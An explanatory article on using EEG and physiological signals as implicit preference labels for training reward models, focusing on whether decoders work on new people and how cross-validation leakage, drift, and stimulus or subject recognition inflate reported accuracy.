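# EEG and Bodily Signals as Preference Labels for Reward Models: Do Decoders Work on People They Were Not Trained On?

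## How a reaction could become a reward label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, by how much people would prefer them. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores to train the other model. People usually give these judgements deliberately, by rating outputs or choosing between them, and such judgements are called explicit labels. Some researchers propose to infer preferences instead from signals recorded while a person looks, listens or reads. These include electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage changes on the scalp, and bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. A label that software infers from a person's signals or behaviour, without asking them, is called an implicit label.

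The decoder, the software that makes the inference, must also be trained, and brains and bodies differ a good deal from person to person. The idea's practical value therefore depends heavily on whether a decoder works on people it was not trained on, and on what exactly it has learned from the signals.

Suppose a designer needs a poster that warns drivers about foxes on the road at night. She asks an image generator for one, puts on an electrode cap and a few finger sensors, and looks at two pictures. Picture A shows a charming fox on bright moonlit snow, but the fox has five legs. She would use picture B, which is dark and unsettling and shows a correctly drawn fox frozen in the headlights.

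### Learning a score from choices

In ordinary reward modelling the designer would click on B, and that click would be the label. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), that developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two candidates than to produce an ideal answer. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook of the same name (2025) that most popular image generators, including Midjourney, show several pictures for each request, and that the companies train on which one the user picked. Some projects collect finer judgements, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but they often reduce these to A or B before training.

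The standard way to get from clicks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is an unrestricted score, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each picture a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring picture 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%.

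Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores B one point above A, the loss is 0.31 when the label is B and 1.31 when the label is A. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process, over many pairs, as logistic regression on reward differences. For text, developers usually replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a small one that returns a single number.

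Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. The basic formula also assumes that all judges share one set of hidden scores, which they do not. One common fix, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the difference by a reliability parameter β for each judge, giving sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B))). When β is near zero, the judge's choices are close to random. A noisy decoder would have a low β, much like a careless annotator.

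Once they have a reward model, developers tune the generator towards outputs that score highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimisation can exploit any weakness in the reward model. The generator will produce more of whatever the labels track, whether or not that is preference.

### Why look for labels that nobody has to give

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of a single human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a serious collection effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, stress that labelling also demands sustained attention, and propose decoding preferences from EEG while people just read. According to *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), sessions with explicit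 feedback tend to be short because the work is tiring.

Moon and Lee (2015), in *Perceptual experience analysis for tone-mapped HDR videos*, give two other reasons for using bodily signals. The signals can be recorded continuously, whereas a questionnaire gives one answer at the end, and they might avoid some of the bias in people's ratings. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, have in mind people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who may have clear preferences but no easy way to type or speak them.

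Price is probably the weakest of these motives. Another AI model can label a pair for less than a cent, and recording a person's EEG is unlikely to cost less than having them click an answer. The stronger motives are to reduce the effort of labeling, to include people who cannot easily answer, and to keep people involved. On the last point, Harada and Oseki object that AI feedback saves money by removing humans from the process, and that people often disagree with its verdicts.

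Companies already use implicit labels, such as the time a user spends on a page, a closed tab or a repeated question, as hints about satisfaction. Computers record this behaviour without electrodes, so a decoder has to provide information that the behaviour doesn't.

### What the sensors record

EEG, which Hans Berger invented in 1924, records voltage on the scalp over time. A modern research cap typically holds 32 or 64 electrodes at standard positions, and each one yields a channel. At 64 channels and 1,000 samples a second, three seconds of looking at one picture produce 192,000 numbers. They combine the blurred sum of the activity of very many neurons with noise from eye movements, muscles, shifting wires and electrical interference. Researchers accept this noise because EEG is fairly cheap, lets the person move about, and follows changes within milliseconds.

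One way to summarise a channel is to measure the signal's power in each of several frequency bands. By convention, delta lies below about 4 Hz (cycles per second), theta between 4 and 8, alpha between 8 and 13, beta between 13 and 30, and gamma above roughly 30, though the boundaries vary slightly between papers. Face and scalp muscles also produce electrical activity in the gamma range, which makes gamma power harder to interpret.

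The other common summary is the event-related potential, the response that follows an event at a fixed delay. One example is the P300, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that matters to the person or stands out. Single responses are small compared with the background activity, so researchers repeat the event and average the responses. If the background is unrelated to the event, averaging reduces it by the square root of the number of repetitions, so a hundred trials cut it to a tenth. A preference label cannot rely on averaging, because the designer sees picture A for the first time only once. The decoder has to work from that one trial, using a weighted combination of many channels and time points.

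Peripheral signals come from the body outside the brain. Two electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which rises when the sympathetic nervous system becomes more active and the person sweats more. A plethysmograph clipped to another finger measures the change in blood volume with each heartbeat, which gives the heart rate. Breathing and skin temperature are usually recorded too. These signals mostly change over seconds, so the reaction to picture A may still be under way when picture B appears.

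### Passive brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses brain signals as input to a computer. *BioPyC, an Open-Source Python Toolbox for Offline Electroencephalographic and Physiological Signals Classification* dates the research to Jacques Vidal's work in 1973. For decades, the main purpose of the research was to let people with severe paralysis send commands. Zander and Kothe (2011), in *Towards Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argued for applying the technology to human-machine systems in general. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* summarises their three categories. With an active interface, users deliberately change their brain activity, for example by imagining a hand movement. With a reactive interface, they direct their attention to one of several stimuli, and the system detects which. A passive interface monitors users' state while they do something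 else, without their sending any commands.

The designer looking at her two pictures is using a passive interface. If she were told to imagine squeezing her left hand for A and her right hand for B, the interface would be active and the label explicit, and the EEG cap would just replace the mouse. That may well be the better design for a user who knows what they want but cannot move. It would not help an annotator who is tired of choosing, because they would still have to choose.

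Decoders for such systems differ in whose data they are trained on. A subject-dependent decoder is trained on some of the designer's recordings and tested on others. A subject-independent decoder is trained only on other people's recordings and tested on hers. Many systems fall between the two and use calibration, which fits the decoder to each new user with a modest number of labelled recordings.

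Calibrating a decoder to a new person requires explicit answers, which reduces the labeling effort it saves. If the designer must click through a hundred pairs before the decoder works on her, and then looks at only two hundred more, she has still labeled a third of the pairs by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) names calibration for every user as an obstacle to wider use. A subject-independent decoder would avoid this step, making it easier to collect labels from many people.

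### From two pictures to one label

Suppose the screen shows the designer picture A for three seconds, then plain grey, then picture B. The pictures appear separately because, with both on the screen, it would be impossible to tell from the recording alone which picture caused which response. Sensors record the designer's reactions, and software removes blinks and extracts the stretch of signal for each picture. The decoder estimates the probability of "satisfied" from each stretch, say 58% for A and 71% for B. The higher-scoring picture counts as the chosen one, a rule Harada and Oseki use for pairs of texts. The label "B preferred to A" then goes into the reward model's training set, just as it would if the designer had clicked on B.

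The reward model then receives the request, the two pictures and the label, but not the EEG, so it can later score new pictures without EEG recordings. These inputs don't show whether a label was decoded or clicked, or whether a decoded label is reliable, unless the developers also include the decoder's confidence.

Comparing two pictures within one person helps because it removes that person's baseline. The decoder's score for person i can be written as a(i) + b(i)·s, where s is the state of interest. Subtracting one picture's score from the other's cancels the offset a(i), which might come from a naturally fast heart or dry skin, but leaves the factor b(i). If the response runs in the opposite direction in some people, b(i) is negative for them and all their labels are reversed.

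### Four things a signal might reflect

Even a decoder that reliably separates A from B may be responding to something other than preference. Brouwer, Zander and colleagues (2015), in *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state*, warn that mental states and bodily signals do not correspond one to one. Attention can slow the heart and change skin conductance, and relaxation also slows the heart. In the designer's case, the sensors could have picked up at least four different things, and these do not all favour the same picture.

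If picture A is much brighter than picture B, a decoder could tell the two recordings apart by brightness alone, because the visual system responds to brightness, contrast and edges whether or not the viewer likes them. If the people in its training data happened to like bright pictures, the decoder would look like it was detecting preference. A good check is to test the decoder on people who disagree about the same pair, because the pictures are then identical for everyone and only the preference varies.

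Unexpected details, such as the fox's fifth leg, draw attention and produce a response of their own, and a delightful surprise may produce one as readily as a mistake. Whether surprise can stand in for preference depends on the setting. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), people watched a cursor move across a grid with a marked target. A response to a violated expectation could reasonably count as "wrong direction" because the viewers knew where the cursor ought to go, whereas a request for a fox poster has no marked target.

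Picture B makes the designer uneasy, and this felt emotion is again separate from her choice. Researchers commonly describe emotions by valence, how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, how activated the person is. A valence decoder would label A as the winner, but an arousal decoder might well pick B. Brouwer and colleagues note that emotion studies often compare emotions without matching them for arousal, so an apparent marker of one emotion may only reflect how activated people were. They add that strong fear generally speeds up the heart, while unpleasant pictures usually slow it, probably because looking at a threatening picture calls for attention rather than flight.

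The designer prefers B, given this request and this alternative. If she were illustrating a children's book, she might choose A once someone had removed the leg, even though it would be no brighter or more charming than before. The r in the Bradley–Terry formula stands for preference in this sense, which is the only one of the four that a reward model needs. Labels that tracked the other three would teach a generator to make foxes that are brighter, stranger or sweeter.

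Surprise can still be a useful proxy for preference. Most people dislike pictures of animals with extra legs, so a surprise signal might catch gross errors like these quite well. But training on the reward changes the generator. Once it stops drawing five-legged foxes, people are choosing between competent pictures, and surprise probably has much less to do with which one they prefer.

If the designer has just clicked on B with nobody watching, and the decoder returns A, there is little reason to side with the decoder, which learned what "satisfied" looks like from explicit answers of the same sort. People do misreport, especially under social pressure or from memory, but neither applies to this click. Brouwer and colleagues observe that non-experts tend to treat brain recordings as objective truth, even when they contradict the person's own account.

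## How a decoder is tested, and how a test can mislead

Researchers test a decoder by training it on some labelled recordings and counting how often it returns the right label for the rest. EEG datasets are small, so they usually use cross-validation, in which they repeat the training and testing several times, hold out a different part of the data (a "fold") each time, and average the scores.

Plain accuracy is a poor score when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the designer likes 80 of the 100 pictures she sees. A decoder that returns "satisfied" every time is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of correct answers within each class:

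balanced accuracy = (1/K) × Σ (correct answers in class k / recordings in class k),

where K is the number of classes. The constant decoder gets all the liked pictures right and none of the disliked ones, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. A decoder that recognises 72 of the 80 liked pictures and 6 of the 20 disliked ones has a plain accuracy of 78% but a balanced accuracy of only 60%. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, reviewed 101 papers on DEAP, a public dataset in which 32 people watched and rated 40 one-minute music videos. Only 38 of the papers reported any measure that would reveal this kind of imbalance.

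### Six ways to split the same recordings

Suppose forty people watch a set of clips on two different days and rate each clip. Each viewing of a clip is a trial. To get more training examples, software cuts the recording of each trial into short windows, and every window gets the rating that the person gave the clip. Researchers can hold out any of six things for testing.

| Held out | What a high score shows | What else could produce it |
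|---|---|---|
| Time windows | The decoder can fill gaps in a recording it has mostly seen | Slow drift that identifies the trial |
| Whole trials | It works on further trials by a known person | The same clip in another trial; habits of that person or session |
| Stimuli | It works on new content for a known person | Patterns peculiar to that person or day |
| Sessions | It survives another day and a refitted cap | Familiar clips and a familiar person |
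| People | It needs no calibration for these clips | Recognising a clip and recalling its usual rating |
| People and stimuli together | It works on a new person judging something new | Features that liked clips share, such as brightness |

Developers who want to label new outputs using signals from new annotators need the last of these tests. If they plan to calibrate the decoder to each annotator, they can test it on known people, but they still need new stimuli and preferably a later session.

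In experiments on which of two talkers a listener is attending to, several trials may use parts of the same story, so holding out a trial does not always hold out its story. *CoupleFlow* (2026) therefore distinguishes a split that holds out whole trials from one that also keeps their stories out of training. Testing on a new session sometimes lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), mixing sessions, runs or blocks instead of holding one out raised accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, but scores were between 25% and 33% either way, so there was little accuracy to lose.

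### A decoder that only knows the time

One person watches eight clips in random order, each four minutes and forty seconds long, with a short pause between them. She likes four and dislikes four. Software cuts each clip into 28 ten-second windows, which makes 224 labelled examples. During the session, her finger warms from 32.0 to 33.6 °C, about 0.2 degrees per clip, regardless of what is on the screen.

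If we hold out one window from the middle of clip 5, when her finger is at 32.9 °C, the other 27 windows of that clip stay in the training data. A very simple decoder copies the label of the training window with the closest temperature. That window is also from clip 5, so the label is correct. The same happens for the other windows, and the decoder scores close to 100%. It would still score close to 100% if eight coin tosses replaced her eight ratings, because it only identifies which clip was playing.

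When all of clip 5 is held out, the decoder can no longer copy a label from another window of the same clip. The closest temperatures now belong to clips 4 and 6, and her ratings of those clips are unrelated to her rating of clip 5. Three of the other seven clips share clip 5's rating and four do not, so the copied label is right about 43% of the time. The test is also much smaller than it looked, because the 224 windows contain only eight independent ratings.

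EEG drifts as well. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, list shifting electrodes, fading nervousness and growing drowsiness among the causes. People with tired eyes may squint, which adds high-frequency muscle activity. Together, several such processes can give each stretch of a recording its own signal pattern.

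Khan and colleagues measured the effect on DEAP with a decoder much like the one above, which gave each window the majority label of its five nearest neighbours. When trained and tested on the same person, it classified valence with about 53% accuracy if each video counted as one example. When they cut each video into six windows and mixed these across the training and test sets, accuracy rose above 90%, and with sixty windows it was nearly 100%. When they held out whole videos for testing, accuracy stayed around 52% regardless of the number of windows. Of the 101 papers they reviewed, 58 appeared to have mixed windows this way.

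In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrode caps on ten watermelons to rule out any contribution from a brain. They cut the recordings into trials like DEAP's and assigned each trial to one of four classes. When windows from the same trial appeared in both the training and test sets, a small neural network reached 89% accuracy, against 25% by chance. When whole trials were held out for testing, accuracy fell to 25%. Filtering out slow changes in the signal did not solve the problem, because any frequency band could give high accuracy.

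Leaving a gap between training and test windows may not prevent inflated scores. In *The more, the better?* (2024), no test window was adjacent to a training window, yet predictions were usually almost perfect once the model had been trained on another part of the same person's recording.

This matters especially for passive interfaces, because mental states such as workload are usually induced for minutes at a time. White and Power (2023) examined such designs in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*. According to Schroeder and colleagues, White and Power randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks, and accuracy with mixed windows did not fall. In Schroeder and colleagues' own comparison of workload decoders on 74 people, ignoring the block structure changed accuracy by up to 12.7 points for one type of classifier and up to 30.4 for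 another. The choice of split can therefore change the result of a comparison between two decoders.

### The dispute over block designs

In the best-known case, Spampinato and colleagues published EEG in 2017 from six people who had looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 categories, for half a second each. They reported that a neural network could identify the category from the EEG 82.9% of the time, where chance is 2.5%. But all 50 photographs in a category were shown in one uninterrupted block, and the test photographs came from the same blocks as the training ones.

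Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reran the published code on the published data and got about 94% accuracy. They then gave the network a single millisecond of signal from a random moment in each presentation, and it still reached 93%. A brain's response to a photograph unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so it is hard to explain this result as recognition of what the photograph showed. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, every classifier they tried fell to between about 2% and 4%.

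They also recorded a new person, once with the photographs in blocks and once with them shuffled. On the unfiltered signal, a simple linear classifier scored 100% on the blocked recording and at chance on the shuffled one. Finally, they gave all the photographs in each shuffled block one arbitrary label, wrong for most of them, and accuracy returned to 100%.

The original team, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated their result, but put the accuracy after proper filtering at about 50%, still twenty times chance. They attributed Li and colleagues' findings to sessions of over 23 minutes without breaks, compared with about four minutes in their own experiment. They also tested a classifier on EEG recorded during the ten-second blank screens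 between blocks. A classifier that relied on drift should assign a blank screen to the category shown just before or after it, but theirs did so only slightly more often than chance.

The blank-screen test supports their case, but the 50% result is less persuasive because they kept the original splits. Each person saw each category in only one block, so no analysis of one person's data can separate the category from the time at which it appeared. Xu and colleagues cut their watermelon recordings into the same 40 blocks and got 89% accuracy. Researchers still dispute how much of the original accuracy came from drift, but the fall to chance on a new person matters more for anyone who wants labels without calibration.

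Xu and colleagues suggest that drift in the training data can cause a decoder to learn the wrong rule, which then fails on new people even if their EEG contains something useful. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence against the decoder than against the signal. The safest remedy is to shuffle the stimuli when recording. A study that shows all the outputs of a good generator first and those of a bad one afterwards also has a block design.

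### Recognising the person

A decoder can also score well by recognising people, if each person's recordings all have the same label and the same people appear in the training and test sets. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a network to distinguish 49 patients with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The network was 99.8% accurate when they split two-second segments at random between the two sets, but 53.0% accurate (95% interval 43.1% to 64.8%) when they tested it on people it had not been trained on. Of 63 published studies on EEG and disease, only 17 had clearly avoided putting the same person's data in both sets.

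The second experiment is closer to preference decoding because the label changes within a person. A network trained to detect epileptic seizures in 14 patients scored 79.1% when segments from the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, and 65.1% on new patients. The drop was smaller than in the first experiment because recognising a patient does not reveal whether a seizure is happening. Preferences probably behave similarly, except that some annotators like nearly everything, and a decoder that recognises them can guess that they liked an item.

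*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across more than 100,000 trained models. When segments were mixed between training and test sets, three of the four network types identified Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy. On new people, the smallest network did best, with a median balanced accuracy of 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for a three-way classification that included Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy fell much less for left and right hand movements, real or imagined.

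Decoders can transfer to new people. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, which used recordings of 121 children, older methods lost more than 24 points when tested on children excluded from training, but a compact neural network still reached 72.7%. Most recent benchmarks for large EEG models split training and test data by person. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) notes that one benchmark still uses subject-dependent splits for emotion recognition, the task closest to preference decoding.

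### Recognising the clip

Even when a decoder is tested on new people, it can use a shortcut if everyone watched the same clips. A sudden bang 40 seconds into a clip produces a similar response in many brains, so a decoder can learn to recognise the clip and give the label that clip had in training. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested this on two datasets, FACED (123 people, 28 clips) and SEED (15 people, 15 clips), whose designers had assigned one emotion to each clip. They could identify the clip from the internal representations of three published decoders six to fifteen times as often as chance.

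They then held out people and clips together. The table below shows the balanced accuracy for telling positive clips from negative ones in FACED. For the last column, they scrambled the training labels so that there was nothing to learn.

| Decoder | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
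| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

With scrambled labels, accuracy should be 50%, but it was about 60% because the published methods stop training at whichever point gives the best score on the test fold. Compared with that 60% baseline, CLISA and DAEST had learned almost nothing that worked on new people and new clips, although DAEST had looked like the best of the three methods. MSHCL still scored about 16 points above the baseline, but even this may be optimistic because an earlier stage of training had used all the clips, including the test clips.

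Across both datasets and after correcting for the inflated baseline, the new clips cost the decoders between 2 and 44 points.

Preference ratings differ between people, so a decoder that only recognises the clip is less accurate, but it can still score well. If 80% of viewers like clip 3, a decoder that recognises clip 3 can predict that a new viewer will like it and be right about 80% of the time. Such a decoder is of no use to a reward model, because a newly generated picture has no earlier ratings.

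### Tuning on the test data

Even when the data are split correctly, information from the test data can leak into a decoder through the researchers' choice of features and settings. When Khan and colleagues used all the data to pick the most informative EEG features for valence, balanced accuracy was 75.3%. It was 59.4% when they used only the training data. Tuning the classifier's settings using the test data raised accuracy from 50.5% to 77.6%.

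Researchers must also choose when to stop training a neural network. They normally stop when the score on a separate validation set no longer improves. Many use the test people for this instead, including those who built the three emotion decoders. Del Pup and colleagues compared that practice with nested cross-validation, which keeps one group of people for deciding when to stop and another for the final score. In the two disease tasks, fewer than 10% of people had higher scores with nesting than without it. Nesting also changed which network scored best, from a larger one to the smallest.

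### Chance and small samples

Guessing between two classes averages 50% correct in the long run, but it often does better in a small dataset. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites simulations by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on meaningless two-class labels. If the trials are independent and the classes equally common, the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. With 200 trials, a decoder must exceed 56% to beat chance at the usual 5% level, according to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*. With 80 trials, the threshold in *From pronounced to imagined* is 58.75%. With the eight clips of the constructed example, the decoder would need seven right, or 88%, because guessing gets six or more right about 14% of the time. Counting the 224 windows as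 independent would lower the threshold to about 55%, which is far too low.

A test on a small sample can miss a real effect or suggest a false one. Suppose researchers test a decoder on four new people and get accuracies of 48%, 57%, 63% and 72%. The mean is 60% and the standard deviation is about 10 points, so the standard error of the mean is 10/√4 = 5 points. With four people, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean (the value from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), or about 16 points. The true average could plausibly lie between 44% and 76%.

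This result is "not significant" because the interval includes 50%, but the interval also includes 75%, which would be excellent accuracy for a decoder. If the true average were 60% and people varied by 10 points, an experiment with four people would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect, a probability called its statistical power. Testing ten people would raise the power to about 80%.

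Real decoders can vary more than that. In *Temporal Context and Architecture* (2026), a decoder tested on people it was not trained on averaged 55.9%, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points and individual results from 21% to 100%. With that spread, testing four people would give an interval of plus or minus 25 points. Adding people does not make up for a shortage of stimuli, because a hundred people who all watch the same eight clips provide good evidence about new people but very little about new clips.

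### What to check in a paper

- **The unit of splitting.** A claim about new annotators and new outputs needs both held out together. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of studies named their cross-validation method but only 25% explained how they had divided the data.
- **The order of presentation.** Liked and disliked stimuli should alternate unpredictably. A useful comparison is a decoder that receives only the time since the session began; if it does as well as the EEG, the EEG has added nothing.
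- **The preparation of the data.** *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends choosing features and channels separately within each training fold. The same applies to the averages used for normalising the signals.
- **The number of attempts.** *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) warns about papers that try several processing pipelines or random starting points and report the ones that worked.
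- **A run with scrambled labels.** It should go through the whole procedure, including tuning and stopping, and its score is the real chance level.
- **Results for each person.** A paper should give balanced accuracies person by person, the number of people and of separate stimuli, and an interval around the mean. An average of 60% could come from a modest effect in everyone or a strong one in a few.

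## Decoding the perceived quality of images, video and sound

Engineers who design video compression and phone networks need to know how good a picture or voice seems to users. They call this quality of experience, and usually measure it by asking a panel to rate each clip and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score. For more than a decade, some of them have tried to estimate it from EEG and bodily signals instead. Their experiments are the closest precedent for decoded preference labels, because people only watch or listen while a decoder estimates their opinion of the quality.

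Most of these experiments degrade the clip in a known way, for instance by compressing it heavily. A decoder can then score well by detecting the defect, whether or not it bothers anyone. Training a reward model requires the person's opinion of the clip, whereas a developer could find the defect by comparing the file with the original.

### Five viewers and eight clips

Ordinary digital video stores brightness in 256 steps, so the darkest and brightest parts of a scene lose detail. High-dynamic-range (HDR) video keeps a wider range of brightness. Few screens could display it in 2015, so Moon and Lee used tone mapping, which compresses the wider range into the ordinary one while trying to preserve contrast.

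The researchers filmed four scenes: a hall with a glass wall, small objects in a candlelit room, drifting clouds, and a window with a moving blind. Each scene lasted 20 to 50 seconds and had an HDR and an ordinary version. Five people watched the eight clips in random order, with ten seconds of grey screen before each one as a baseline. Sensors recorded 32-channel EEG, skin conductance, pulse, breathing and skin temperature. Each person's recording took six minutes in total.

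People gave the ratings used as labels at a second viewing, after their signals had been recorded. They watched the two versions of each scene one after the other and scored each clip from 1 to 9 for contrast, interest and overall quality. HDR clips averaged 6.9 for overall quality and ordinary clips 5.7. In direct comparisons, however, the preference for HDR was fairly mild, averaging only 0.45 on a scale where 1 meant "slightly better".

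Moon and Lee cut each person's recording into 28 ten-second windows. From each window they computed 124 EEG features (the power in four frequency bands at 31 electrodes) and 13 peripheral features, kept those that best separated the classes in the training data, and passed them to a small neural network. One task was to distinguish HDR from ordinary video, and the other two were to distinguish high ratings (above 5) from the rest. The rating tasks included only four viewers because Moon and Lee excluded one whose ratings fell too heavily into a single class. The table gives accuracy for the HDR task and balanced accuracy for the rating tasks.

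| Task | Tested on | EEG | Peripheral signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDR or ordinary version | Same person | 69.9% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| HDR or ordinary version | New person | 56.6% | 58.6% | 54.8% |
| High or low rated contrast | Same person | 73.8% | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| High or low rated contrast | New person | 57.0% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| High or low rated overall quality | Same person | 78.7% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
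| High or low rated overall quality | New person | 54.4% | 59.3% | 57.3% |

All the same-person results were significantly above chance. On new people, only the results for telling the two versions apart were.

Leakage may have inflated the same-person figures, because the test held out one window at a time and left the rest of the clip in the training data. The 28 windows share only eight ratings. The slowly drifting peripheral signals beat EEG in all three tasks, as would be expected with leakage. Moon and Lee also tried 20-second windows, which leave at most two per clip, and the EEG accuracy for telling the versions apart fell from 69.9% to 58.7%. This doesn't prove leakage, because longer windows also leave fewer training examples, and five-second windows did no better than ten-second ones. Even so, the 90.9% is very weak evidence of how the decoder would handle a clip that the person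 had not yet seen.

### What carried over to new people

The tests on new people avoid this problem. The networks could identify which version a new person was watching, but could not reliably predict that person's rating. This shows only that the networks could detect a physical difference between the stimuli in new people's signals. They may have picked up the brightness and contrast of the HDR clips or, since everyone watched the same eight clips, learned to recognise particular ones, and neither ability would help a reward model.

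The study is compatible with both no transfer of the judgement and a modest amount. The averages for the two kinds of task are almost the same: with peripheral signals, 58.6% for the version and 59.3% for overall quality. With only four people, the study would probably have missed a true average of 60%.

Combining EEG and peripheral signals helped within a person but not on new people. Moon and Lee fused the two networks by computing, for each class,

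fused score = P(EEG)^w × P(peripheral)^(1−w),

where each P is the probability that one network gives to the class and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the EEG network puts "high quality" at 70% and the peripheral network puts it at 20%. The fused answer is "high" if w is above about 0.62 and "low" if it is below, so the weight can decide the label.

Moon and Lee learned w from the training data and compared it with the value that would have been best for the test data. The root-mean-square difference between the two was 0.04 within a person. On new people it was 0.50, and for overall quality 0.60. A fixed weight of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5, so for overall quality, learning the weight from other people was worse than fixing it at 0.5. The best weight for 28 windows depends partly on chance, but people probably do differ in which of their signals react. On new people, fusion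 did worse than either signal type alone in the version task and scored between them in both rating tasks.

### Flat and 3D video

A group in Lausanne recorded a larger sample of sixteen people and analysed the recordings several times. The participants watched 28 one-minute clips filmed at the Montreux Jazz Festival, which showed seven scenes, each in flat and 3D versions and with light and heavy compression. Everyone wore 3D glasses throughout, so that the glasses would not reveal the version, and rated each clip immediately after watching it. This is a better design than Moon and Lee's because the rating and the signals come from the same viewing.

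*User-independent classification of 2D versus 3D multimedia experiences through EEG* tried to tell 2D clips from 3D ones in people the decoder was not trained on. According to Moon and Lee's survey, EEG reached 54.7% accuracy, while heart rate and breathing did not work. Sixteen people each watched 28 clips, so the decoder was right on about 245 of 448 viewings, compared with 224 expected from guessing. As in the HDR study, the decoder identified a physical property of the video in new people, but only weakly.

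Kroupi, Hanhart and colleagues, in *Modeling Immersive Media Experiences by Sensing Impact on Subjects*, tried to predict people's ratings from EEG and peripheral signals. Converted to balanced accuracy, their EEG results were 54.5% for how much people liked the content, 54% for how real the scene felt, 52% for the amount of depth and 48.5% for overall quality. The first three were significantly above chance. Peripheral signals alone predicted none of the four ratings.

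Kroupi and colleagues call these decoders subject-independent, but they describe splitting the data into halves ten times and do not mention keeping each person's recordings together. If the same people appeared in both halves, the decoders had an advantage they would not have with a new person, and they still failed on overall quality. This failure is therefore more informative than the one in Moon and Lee's four-person test. Kroupi and colleagues suspect that viewers meant different things by "overall quality", some caring more about sharpness and others about depth.

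An earlier analysis fitted separate decoders for each of the sixteen people. For how real the scene felt, Moon and Lee's survey reports a correlation of 0.65 between the decoded and actual classes, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That analysis used a different type of classifier, so the comparison is rough, but the drop from its result to one a few points above chance is large.

The 54.5% result for liking the content is the closest this literature comes to decoding a reward label. How much people like a clip can differ from how they rate its quality. Across the 28 clips, average overall quality correlated only 0.34 with average liking, since whether someone enjoys an interview with Quincy Jones has little to do with how heavily the file was compressed. In Moon and Lee's study, the correlation between quality and interest was 0.84, perhaps because viewers rated two versions of the same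 scene one after the other. A good decoder of technical quality would help in choosing between two renderings of one picture, but much less in choosing between two different pictures.

The same recordings also contained a possible marker of how much viewers liked a clip, not just of its defects. Kroupi, Hanhart and colleagues' *EEG Correlates During Video Quality Perception* found that alpha power over the right front of the head rose with rated quality. Alpha power tends to fall where the cortex is active, which suggests that this area was more active during poor clips. Other research connects right frontal activity with withdrawal, the urge to get away from something unpleasant. But the analysis covered ten brain regions in six frequency bands, and about three of sixty such correlations would look significant by chance. When the group later tried to decode overall quality from these recordings,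 the alpha band did not work either.

### Sudden and flickering defects

Decoders do much better when a defect appears abruptly and at a precisely known time. Scholler, Bosse and colleagues, in *Towards a Direct Measure of Video Quality Perception using EEG*, showed nine people eight-second clips of a chequerboard under rippling water. In most clips the picture quality dropped at a random moment, and afterwards people reported whether they had noticed a change. A P300, the positive peak that follows a noteworthy event, appeared 400 to 600 milliseconds after the drop. It was larger for the kinds of change that people noticed more often.

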